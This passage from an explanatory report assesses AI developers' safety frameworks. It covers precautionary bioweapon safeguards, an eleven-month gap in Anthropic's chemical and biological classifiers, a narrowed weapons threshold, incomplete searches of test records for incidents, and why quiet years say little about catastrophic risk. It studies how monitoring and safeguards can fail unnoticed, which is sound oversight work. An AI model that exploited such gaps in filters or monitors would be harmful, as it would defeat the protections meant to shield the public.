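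It is uncertain how much of the 13% decline in the American study is due to AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which hurt young programmers regardless of AI. The decline remained when the study excluded technology firms, so these cuts are unlikely to explain all of it. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks.

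No framework had a provision for this harm, which would have built up through thousands of separate decisions not to fill a junior post.

### A precaution that changed three releases

The frameworks came closest to working as intended on biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards without proof of danger, reversing the usual burden of proof. Without a threshold agreed in advance, a company could have cited the same uncertainty as a reason to release the model without safeguards.

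Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons had had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its past estimate of the risk as a result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appears to describe the same lapse. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than the figure of 133 million suggests, but the framework's best-known safeguard was missing from a very large number of conversations.

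Anthropic had also narrowed its higher weapons threshold from models that could "significantly help" people make new kinds of weapon to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic applies the same minimum protections at both of its weapons thresholds, which limits the effect of the change. Still, rewording a threshold as a company's models approach it weakens the original promise. Mowshowitz would set a much higher bar for such changes, although he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release.

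The public knows about the gap because Anthropic's framework requires regular Risk Reports, but GovAI notes that these reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the reports but had not done so by August.

### Uneven records and rare disasters

Anthropic appears in this evidence more than any other developer, partly because it published more. A company that never searches its test records will have no incidents to report, and even a search can miss some. The office of Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether its three July incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, which Anthropic had missed because its first search, of about 141,000 records, left out a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic later scanned 481 million records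 and found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

Public databases do not give a reliable count of AI harms. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards, and its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is about the publication of a risk report. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. Counting such entries would partly measure how often companies discuss risk, and would make the most open companies look the most dangerous.

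It would also be unfair to judge a framework for rare catastrophes by how many common harms it failed to prevent. The fake sexual images show that xAI's framework was narrow and that the company's other safeguards were inadequate, but they are not evidence of how well the framework handles biological weapons.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence of whether the frameworks work. If, to use invented figures, the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 2% without the frameworks and 1% with them, the chance of two years without one would be 96% without the frameworks and 98% with them. The frameworks would have halved the risk, but two quiet years would be almost as likely without them. Checks on whether safeguards are running are more informative, because a filter can fail millions of times before anyone tries to build a weapon.
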